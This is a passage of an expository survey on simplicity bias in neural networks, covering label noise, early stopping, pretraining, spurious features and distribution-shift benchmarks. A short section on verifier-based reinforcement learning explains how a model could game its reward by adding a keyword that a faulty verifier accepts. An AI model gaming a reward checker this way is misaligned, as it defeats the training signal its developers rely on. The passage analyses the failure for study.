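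Even with perfect timing, early stopping would not have matched early-learning regularization. With a different network and 80% label noise on CIFAR-10, standard training peaked at 62.9% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for an extended version of the method. Much of that advantage came from the extensions, which average the network's weights over time, train two networks together and blend training images. Without them, the method reached 72.5% in a separate test at the same noise level.

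On Clothing1M, a dataset of a million shopping photographs with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong, the basic method raised accuracy only from 69.10% to 72.87%. The gain may be smaller because naturally occurring mistakes are easier to learn than random ones, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping also needs information beyond the noisy labels. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) describes two ways to choose when to stop. If correctly labelled validation examples are available, training stops when the error on them is lowest. If only the noise rate is known, training stops when the training error falls to that rate, because a network that had learned only the true pattern would disagree with exactly 40% of its training labels if 40% were wrong.

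Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested a rule for stopping training that uses only the network's predictions. The rule stops training when the average of a measure peaks. This measure is low when predictions are uniform or certain and highest in between. On MNIST, the rule did about as well as established ones when up to 40% of labels were wrong, but much worse at 60% and above.

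In some settings with label noise, accuracy on new data falls during training and then rises again, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent. *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) notes that longer training can give better results than conventional early stopping in such cases.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The network learns the clean pattern first only if the correct label is more common in each class than any single wrong label. This is still true with ten classes and 80% of labels replaced at random, since about 28% of the images in a class have the correct label and about 8% have each wrong one. Baygorrea and Gomes also gave every MNIST image a random wrong label. Accuracy on new images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had still learned a simple pattern, which was to avoid the true class.

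Mistakes can also outweigh the correct labels for just one kind of input. Suppose the 20 mislabelled photographs in the linear example all show calves labelled "no cow", and the model receives one more number, which is 1 for calves and 0 otherwise. The mistakes now form a simple pattern, and all 20 push the weight on that number in the same direction. The model adopts the wrong labels at the third step instead of the 47th, and it also mislabels new photographs of calves.

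Human mistakes partly resemble this. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR training images, with three workers for each CIFAR-10 image and one for each CIFAR-100 image. Workers often confused similar classes, such as trucks and cars. To test whether the mistakes also depended on the particular image, Wei and colleagues divided each class into five clusters of similar images and compared the mistakes in each cluster with synthetic ones that depended only on the class. The human mistakes differed from the synthetic ones by far more than chance would explain.

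They then trained networks on the human labels and on synthetic labels with the same rates of confusion between classes. "Majority" uses the most common of the three labels, and "worst" uses a wrong label if any of the three was wrong.

| Human labels | Wrong labels (%) | Accuracy with standard training (%) | Extra accuracy with synthetic mistakes, standard training (points) | Extra accuracy with synthetic mistakes, early-learning regularization (points) |
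|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority | 9.03 | 87.77 | 4.35 | −0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, first worker | 17.23 | 85.02 | 6.01 | −0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 40.21 | 77.69 | 9.00 | −1.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.20 | 55.50 | 1.20 | 1.05 |

Under standard training, human labeling mistakes did more damage than synthetic ones at the same rate, and the networks memorized them more easily. But on CIFAR-10, early-learning regularization did slightly better with human mistakes than with synthetic ones. So the method can still work when mistakes depend on the input, perhaps because the correct label was still the most common one for most kinds of image.

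In CIFAR-100, however, workers gave pine trees, shrews and streetcars one particular wrong label more often than the correct one. A network that learns the most common label first will start with the mistake, so stopping training early cannot help on these classes. Some of the workers' "mistakes" are also debatable. Several pictures with the official label "flatfish" show a man holding a flatfish, and workers tended to choose "man".

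*Label Noise* (2024) shows that, when mistakes may depend on the input, training as if all labels were correct is already close to the best possible in the worst case. A more sophisticated method can do better only by assuming something more specific about the mistakes or the true pattern.

### Rare examples with correct labels

Early stopping can also discard correct information. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) counts a label as memorized if a model trained with the example predicts that label, but a model trained without it probably would not. Feldman argues that near-optimal accuracy can require such memorization. Many datasets have a long tail of unusual cases, each with only one or a few training examples. No common pattern predicts their labels, so a model that doesn't memorize them will also get similar cases wrong later.

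Suppose that in the linear example the 20 exceptional labels are correct, but the photographs show 20 rare breeds of cow that the shared number scores as "no cow". Each private number now equals 1 for every picture of one breed, including new ones. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the model still needs 47 steps to get the breeds right. Stopping earlier protects it from random mistakes but makes it fail on every new picture of a rare breed. Early-learning regularization has a similar drawback, because the added term makes it harder to learn a correct label that contradicts the network's early predictions.

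*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimates how removing individual training examples would change the predictions of models trained on real images. Some of the memorized examples were outliers or had wrong labels, but others significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. The paper concludes that limiting memorization, including by shortening training, will probably reduce accuracy more for under-represented groups. The evidence about early stopping is indirect, since the experiments removed examples instead of stopping training sooner.

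Memorizing rare examples may also help a model handle new combinations of features. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare features it has memorized separately.

A learner cannot easily keep the useful exceptions and drop the mistakes. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, points out that training on either kind of example strongly affects the model's prediction for that example. Useful exceptions also improve predictions for other examples, but measuring this requires test data with reliable labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorization may harm a model when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far Feldman's theory applies to more typical datasets.

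### Labels from a weaker model

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trains on labels produced by a weaker one and becomes more accurate than the weaker one. Researchers study it partly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model's mistakes are wrong labels, and researchers hope the strong model will learn the task without copying them.

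Burns and colleagues proposed the approach in 2023. According to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), they recommended training the strong model on the weak labels for only a few epochs. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, early stopping improved results, and longer training could worsen them, on some language tasks and on ChatGPT reward-modelling data, which is used to train a model to predict which answers people prefer.

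The same paper proves that early stopping can produce the effect in a simplified network with plenty of data, although early stopping is not strictly necessary there. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too much on weak labels and finds that the strong model's performance depends heavily on how good the weak model is.

But a weak model's mistakes are systematic. If it labels every calf "no cow", its labels perfectly fit the simple rule "adult cow", and no choice of when to stop training will make the strong model learn the true rule instead. More calves with the same wrong label only strengthen the mistake. *Limitations of refinement methods* proves more generally that when the weak labels are biased, brief training on them does not bring the strong model to the true function, even with unlimited data.

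Two theoretical papers also distinguish scattered errors from systematic ones. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies networks in which only the output weights are trained. The student learns the target's components at different speeds and picks up the teacher's random errors more slowly, so for a period it outperforms the teacher. However, different components may need different stopping times. If part of the target is too complex for the teacher to represent, no stopping time improves on the teacher by more than a constant factor. The guarantee in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes a limit on the teacher's systematic bias.

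Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, has the same problem when the rewards are unreliable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews cases in which a verifier program decides whether a model's answer is correct. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, regardless of what else the answers contain. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the learning signal is weaker but still favours correct answers.

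If the verifier also accepts any answer that contains a certain keyword, a model can exploit this by adding the keyword to every answer. A model that solves half the problems gets an average reward of 0.45 without the keyword and 1 with it. Adding a keyword is surely simpler than solving the other half of the problems, so a preference for simple solutions favors the exploit over the intended solution. However, the model must produce the keyword often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it.

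## How pretraining changes which features are simple

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights. In practice, developers usually start from a pretrained network, already trained on a large collection of other images or text, and train it further on their own task. A pretrained network turns each input into a list of numbers, its pretrained representation. A feature that takes many layers to compute from pixels or words may take only a weighted sum to compute from these numbers. Pretraining can therefore change which rules are simple for the learner trained on top, even if the learner's preference for simple rules stays the same.

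### The same data in two representations

Suppose a learner receives three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 1 or −1. The label is the product x₁x₂, which is the core feature. In training, x₃ always equals this product, but after the shift it always has the opposite sign. A learner that prefers rules of the lowest degree uses x₃, which has degree 1, instead of x₁x₂, which has degree 2.

Now suppose earlier training produced a network that turns these inputs into z₁ = x₁x₂, z₂ = x₂ and z₃ = x₂x₃. This could happen if the earlier task depended on whether x₁ and x₂ match. The new numbers carry the same information, because x₁ = z₁z₂, x₂ = z₂ and x₃ = z₂z₃. But the core feature is now a single number, while the spurious feature is a product.

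| Representation | Core feature | Spurious feature | Rule the learner adopts | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | x₁x₂ (degree 2) | x₃ (degree 1) | x₃ | 0% |
| Pretrained | z₁ (degree 1) | z₂z₃ (degree 2) | z₁ | 100% |

Compression theory describes the same change in bits. If the sender and receiver already have the pretrained network, the sender only needs to describe what the new task adds to it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), which set out the theory, suggests that pretraining on diverse data reduces the bits needed to describe the robust model. In the earlier numerical example, the spurious model took 100 bits and the robust one 400, and the learner preferred the robust model from 2,000 examples onward. If pretraining cut the 400 bits to 130, the learner would prefer it from 200 examples. If pretraining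 instead cut the spurious model's 100 bits to 10, the learner would need 2,600 examples to prefer the robust model.

Pretraining can also lower the upper edge of the window. If it cut the Bayes-optimal model from 2,400 bits to 700, that model would overtake the 130-bit robust one at 2,850 examples instead of 10,000. Marty and colleagues did not test any of this, since their networks all started from random weights.

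### Extractability in language models

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether the ease of a feature after pretraining predicts its use, in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They wanted to explain why language models such as BERT, an early pretrained transformer, often relied on crude cues after fine-tuning and ignored grammatical structure, even though simple classifiers could recover much of that structure from the models' representations.

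They measured extractability by prequential code length. A feature is more extractable if its labels take fewer bits to encode. To measure a spurious feature, they trained the model to tell sentences that contain only that feature from sentences that contain neither feature. They then divided the spurious feature's code length by the core feature's, so a ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract.

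They also varied the number of counterexamples, which contain the spurious feature without the core feature and have the opposite label. A preliminary test used a small recurrent network without pretraining. The inputs were lists of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors on new counterexamples once 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples were counterexamples. The network kept making errors when the core feature was a match between the first and last numbers, even if counterexamples made up a large part of the data. The code length for that feature was about 398,000 bits, roughly a thousand times that of the spurious feature. That is more bits than it takes to send the labels without a model, because the code length includes the network's early mistakes.

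For the main test, they fine-tuned pretrained models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of core and spurious features. In one pair, the core feature is that a word such as "ever" is within the scope of a negation, and the spurious feature is that the sentence contains a negative word anywhere. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the spurious one and is ungrammatical. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed to reach an F-score above 0.99.

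The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation between this relative extractability and the required share of counterexamples was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a version of BERT trained on more text), −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Relative extractability usually predicted the outcome better than the extractability of either feature alone. Where the core feature was clearly easier, T5 learned the right rule even when its training data had no counterexamples and the two features were perfectly correlated. Shah and colleagues' networks had relied on the wrong feature under the same conditions.

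Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature, which would require changing extractability before fine-tuning. They also measured code length by fine-tuning the whole model on each feature, so the measure depends on the learner, as it does in the coloured-digit test. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on their definitions and finds a similar bias when rewards replace labels.

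Pretraining seems able to create a helpful bias, but only with a lot of data. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on ambiguous data that fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface rule, after checking that the models could represent both features. The models learned to represent useful features early in pretraining but needed far more text before they favoured the grammatical ones.

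### The part played by a few counterexamples

Real training sets often contain some counterexamples by accident. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines their effect on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a training set of 393,000 sentence pairs, the answer is usually yes if the sentences share most of their words. HANS is a test set with many pairs that break this pattern. For instance, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists".

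Without pretraining, BERT scored 49.9% on HANS, about the same as guessing. The pretrained version scored 62.5%, and the larger RoBERTa model scored 77.1%. To find out why, Tu and colleagues searched MNLI for similar exceptions and found 727 pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the first but did not follow from it. From all the pairs where the second sentence did not follow, they then removed those with the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect.

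The pretrained models were therefore better at learning from the few examples that contradicted the word-overlap shortcut, but they were not generally immune to it. This fits Lovering and colleagues' result that an easier core feature reduced the number of counterexamples needed, but usually not to zero.

Accuracy on ordinary test pairs stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth as the model learned from these exceptions. Stopping training after the third pass would therefore have cut this learning short.

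Pretraining helped much less on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that use the same words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The pretrained BERT model scored 36.1%, below the 40.6% of the same model trained from scratch. The training data contained only 247 comparable exceptions, and the distinctions in PAWS are harder to learn than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples of each kind, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with almost 12,000 examples.

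### Features learned but not used

A network that relies on a spurious feature may still have learned the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned an image network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird in every training image. On images that included mismatched backgrounds, its accuracy on the group where it did worst was only 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's worst-group accuracy was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

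The last layer of such a network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features from the layers below. Suppose the bird contributes +1 to the score for "waterbird" and a land background contributes −3. The total is −2, so the network gives the wrong answer although it has detected the bird correctly. Changing the two weights would correct the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scores on Waterbirds are approximately the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background.

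The proposed remedy is to train a network in the standard way, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer on a small dataset in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy, before → after (%) | Average accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
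| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negative words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Groups of people mentioned | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

Average accuracy fell because the spurious features help on the original distribution. The worst-group results are close to the 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% reached by Group DRO, an established method that trains the whole network with group labels for every training example. Changing the features therefore seems to add little on these benchmarks.

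All four networks started from pretrained models, but pretraining is not always necessary. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images that joined a simple digit to a harder picture, similar to those Shah and colleagues used. When the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, a new linear classifier could identify it from the network's last features with high accuracy. This was true even when the simple digit had predicted every training label and the network's own worst-group accuracy was 0%. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the new classifier worked well only if the digit did not always match the label in training. Scrambling part of an image, as Shah and colleagues did, shows what a network's answers depend on, but not everything its layers represent.

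Simplicity bias can affect both which features a network learns and how much weight its last layer gives them. Retraining the last layer corrects only that weighting. It raised the share of images that a standard network classified by shape instead of texture from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on images without the usual textures gave 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also requires a balanced dataset, built by someone who knows which feature is spurious.

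### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning the whole network can undo some of what pretraining provided. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a new last layer. They trained this layer on the ordinary training data, not on group-balanced data as Kirichenko and colleagues did.

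A small example similar to theirs shows the problem. Suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the ideal feature x₁ + x₂. The last layer only has to multiply this feature by 2. But x₂ is 0 in all the training examples. Linear probing still finds the weight 2, which gives the right answer for every input.

Full fine-tuning starts with a new last-layer weight v, say 0, and changes v and the feature together. Because x₂ is 0 in every training example, its coefficient in the feature stays at 1, while the coefficient a of x₁ can change. Fitting the training data requires only that a × v = 2. With very small gradient steps, v² − a² keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends at a ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. The model then computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but gives 1.25 instead of 2 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

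Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks whose training inputs cover only some directions. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with full fine-tuning's, no matter when fine-tuning stops. If the pretrained features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better in distribution because it can adjust them.

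The distortion occurs because the last layer starts far from a good value. If v starts at 2 in the example, the training error is already zero, so training changes nothing. This suggests linear probing first, then fine-tuning the full network. The table gives average accuracy on six in-distribution and ten OOD test sets.

| Method | In-distribution (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
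| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets. The exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, closely resemble the original data, and on CIFAR-10.1 full fine-tuning was almost ten points better. Choosing each method's stopping point and learning rate by OOD accuracy raised full fine-tuning to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

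The evidence that distortion is the reason is weaker. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images more than those of OOD images, as the theory predicted, but only by about 13% (average distances of 0.0188 and 0.0167). Probing before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001.

### Biases in the fine-tuning data

The shifts that Kumar and colleagues study mostly involve new kinds of input, such as photographs after training on sketches. Other shifts change only how often familiar combinations occur. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps with new inputs but not with biases in the fine-tuning data.

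Their theoretical argument concerns logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Each training example changes the weights only along the direction of its own input. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace, gradient descent therefore never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to it. When a best fit exists, the final weights are

ŵ = w_ref + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to the training inputs)

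where w_ref depends only on the training data. Pretraining, which sets the initial weights, thus affects predictions for inputs outside the subspace but has no influence inside it.

To test this on image networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues modified ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one version, a colour tint predicted the class in training but not in the test. In another, the training images had no tint and the test images had a random one. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy after the shift exceeds that expected of a model trained from scratch that was equally accurate before the shift. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness when the tint was a spurious feature, but had substantial effective robustness when tints appeared only in the test. None of 55 pretrained models had more than 1.80 percentage points of effective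 robustness on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs resemble the originals, while some had much more on sketches.

This is compatible with the example of x₁x₂ and x₃, where a change of representation removed the reliance on a spurious feature, because the two features always agreed in training and every test input was therefore a new combination. If they had disagreed in 5% of the training examples, the test inputs would have been familiar, and with enough data the best fit would have depended on the data alone. Between these extremes, pretraining can still reduce the number of such exceptions a learner needs, as Tu and colleagues found. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard that finding as consistent with their rule, which shows that the line between new and familiar inputs is not sharp when exceptions are rare. Effective robustness excludes any gain that accompanies higher ordinary accuracy, so pretraining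 may have changed accuracy after the shift even when effective robustness is zero.

Pretraining can make a spurious feature easier to use. A representation that serves many tasks will encode backgrounds as well as animals, and nothing in it marks the background as the wrong feature for a new task. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on Waterbirds, and it relied heavily on backgrounds. BERT's lower score on PAWS might be another case, although Tu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

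Combining pretraining with balanced data can work well because they address different failures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the combination on satellite images, where a model has to handle later years and regions that are rare in training. Pretraining and last-layer retraining on balanced data corrected largely different mistakes, and the combination corrected most of both.

In another test, they fine-tuned a CLIP model to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs. In the full dataset, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, and fine-tuning on it gave little effective robustness. They then made a set of 64 images by taking photographs of women and adding a copy of each with the hair colour changed. Fine-tuning on this set gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though it contained no men. Networks trained from scratch on such pairs needed many more examples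 to reach similar accuracy. The pretrained model could extend the rule to men, but it needed data in which only hair colour predicted the label.

### Choosing a feature from examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The rule it adopts depends heavily on what earlier training has made easy. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on prompts with 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. For instance, every example labelled 1 was a positive film review and every example labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The label the model then gives a positive restaurant review shows whether it is using sentiment or topic.

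Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to topic, length, and the presence of particular words. Checking whether a review contains the word "food" takes a much shorter program than judging its sentiment, so the models did not simply prefer the feature with the shortest program. But on pairs of sentences, the original version tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to use meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks. If so, that version's choices may reflect familiarity with standard tasks more than a general preference for robust features. On toxic comments, neither version had a clear preference.

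A strong preference is useful only if it matches what the user wants. When the user wanted the less usual rule, such as one based on length or punctuation, the instruction-trained model followed it on 30.5% of test examples. Stating the rule in an instruction raised this to 54.7%, and explaining each example's label raised it to 64.3%. Replacing some of the ambiguous examples with ones that fit only that rule raised it to 51.6%. The original model did slightly worse with an instruction than without one.

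Si and colleagues queried these models in January 2023, so later models may not have the same preferences. The difference between the two versions shows that further training can change which feature a model picks from the same prompt.

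## Evidence from natural datasets

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose the spurious feature, for example by coloring digits or by writing prompts that fit two rules. Data collected for other purposes could show how often simplicity bias causes harm in practice. This is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the features that predict the label in such data, or knows which of them will stop predicting it.

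### Planted, composed and found features

*eX2L* (2026) sorts three common benchmarks by how their spurious features arose. In one of them, coloured digits, researchers deliberately added colour as the spurious feature. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness* (Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan, 2024) uses a version in which the task is to tell digits below five from the rest, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. Colour matches the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. A network that relies on colour therefore scores about 85% in training and 10% on the test set, while one that relies on shape scores 75% on both.

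Researchers made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in about 95% of the training images.

The correlation between gender and hair color in CelebA, the dataset of celebrity photographs, occurs naturally. As noted earlier, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so "not blond" is the better guess for both when only gender is known. Gender changes the best prediction only when the photograph leaves some doubt about hair color, and it then favors "not blond" for men, which is wrong for blond men. They would make up 1% of the images if men and women were equally common. CivilComments, the dataset on toxic comments, also has a naturally occurring correlation. Its spurious features are mentions of race, gender and religion, so no single percentage describes their strength.

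These percentages do not show how much harm to expect, which also depends on how easily a network learns each feature. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, therefore compare two networks on the group where accuracy is lowest. One uses standard training, and the other gives more weight to examples from rare groups. Their statistic is

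K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted network) / P(worst group's labels | standard network)]

A high K means the correlation makes the task much harder for standard training. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the standard network's accuracy across groups.

| Image dataset | Origin of the spurious feature | K | Spread between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Planted | 0.80 | 35.7 |
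| Waterbirds | Composed | 1.32 | 12.7 |
| CelebA | Found | 2.39 | 23.6 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Found | 1.35 | 31.5 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | Found | 0.18 | 9.8 |
| NICO++ (objects in various settings) | Found | −0.47 | 11.1 |

By this measure, planted features do not exaggerate the harm in every natural dataset. The found correlations include both the most and the least harmful in the table. CivilComments has a K of 1.00, but this comes from a language model, so it is not comparable with the other values.

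The amount of data matters even when researchers add the feature themselves. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares standard training on one version of the coloured digits with training on grey images. With 500 examples, standard training scored 69.0% after the shift and grey training scored 82.0%. With 2,000 examples, they scored 90.0% and 93.0%.

### Standard training on new domains

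Domain generalization means learning from several sources of data, called domains, and then making predictions for a new one. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to compare standard training with eight methods designed for this. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, using the same architectures and number of trial settings for every method. Standard training averaged 67.0% on the unseen domains, and the other methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. DomainBed later grew to 14 algorithms, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits it with showing that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

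This result suggests that special methods add little, but it does not show that standard training avoided spurious features, because every method may have failed in similar ways. On wildlife photographs from new locations, for instance, standard training reached only 47.2% and the best alternative 49.3%.

The standard training in DomainBed was also stronger than the name suggests. On all datasets except the two of digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz started from a large pretrained network and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images, turning 10% of them grey. They describe such changes as a way to remove features. A network trained on images of the same object in different colours is less likely to rely on colour.

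According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the coloured digits dataset is the only one of the seven in which the relation between image and label clearly changes between domains. Results on this dataset depended on how they chose each method's settings. The table compares standard training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain.

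| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits, standard → IRM (%) | Average of the other six datasets, standard → IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 52.0 → 51.8 | 69.5 → 68.4 |
| Data from the test domain | 58.5 → 70.2 | 70.7 → 69.0 |

IRM did much better on the coloured digits, but only when its settings were chosen using data from the test domain. Relying on colour improves accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, so choosing settings with that data favours ones that leave the shortcut in place. On the other datasets, IRM did slightly worse whichever data was used. This difference is not visible in an average over all seven datasets.

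Averaging accuracy over domains also hides failures. The coloured digits have three domains, and in one of them colour predicts the opposite label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the usual methods did well on the other two domains and badly on the reversed one. Adding another domain with the usual colours did not help. Adding a second domain with reversed colours brought the worst accuracy much closer to the others. The same methods can therefore look fragile or robust depending on which domains a benchmark includes.

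### Accuracy before and after a shift

If more accurate networks owed their advantage to spurious features, they should lose it after a distribution shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models and usually found that those with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. In those cases, a plot of the two accuracies was close to a straight line once the researchers had stretched both scales near 0% and 100%. The fit is measured by R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

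| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected images) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 (newly collected images) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel methods fell on the same line as neural networks. Changing the model size, the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line but not away from it. These changes presumably also affect how strongly a learner favours simple functions. If so, any resulting change in OOD accuracy under this shift seems to have come with a matching change in ordinary accuracy.

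However, the straight line shows only that differences in ordinary accuracy predict differences in OOD accuracy. Nearly all models lost accuracy after the shifts, possibly because they relied on the same shortcut, so simplicity bias could still have hurt them.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, by Salaudeen, Koyejo and others, argues that many popular benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would make a spurious correlation harmful, so good results on them are no evidence that models avoid such correlations. Suppose a network recognizes cows by grass, and the new test photographs come from another country where cows also stand on grass. Even if the photographs differ in many other ways, the shortcut still works, and a network that uses it better will score higher on both the original test and the new one.

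This is a strong objection to using such benchmarks to test remedies, but a weaker one to using them to estimate how often harm occurs. If most real shifts preserve the correlation between cows and grass, a benchmark without reversals may represent ordinary use quite well. Salaudeen, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, is concerned with critical uses, where even an uncommon failure could matter a great deal.

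A benchmark may also contain harmful shifts that don't show up in its overall score. Suppose model A scores 80% in distribution and model B scores 90%. The shifted test set has 700 ordinary images, on which both models keep these scores, and 300 images with unusual, misleading backgrounds, on which A scores 50% and B scores 40%. B still scores higher overall, 75% to 71%, even though it does worse on the images with misleading backgrounds.

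Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups of images with a method called OODSelect. In widely used benchmarks they found subsets, sometimes more than half of the OOD test set, in which higher in-distribution accuracy predicted lower OOD accuracy. A search like this can turn up some subsets by chance, but they report that the images in theirs are related in meaning, which chance would not explain. Their finding makes a straight line weaker evidence that harmful spurious features are absent, but it does not show that these features were simpler than the core ones.

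Noisy labels can reverse the trend too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with many irrelevant input features can be enough to make models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse after a shift. Spurious features add to the problem when they overshadow the core feature.

### Causal and non-causal columns

Tables of data about people let researchers compare named features. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, each with several domains. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the outcome and compared models trained on these with models trained on all the features.

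Nastl and Hardt found that models with all the features were more accurate than causal models in every task, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal models also lost just as much accuracy between domains. Algorithms that try to discover the causes from data either failed to run or chose features that did no better than those the researchers selected.

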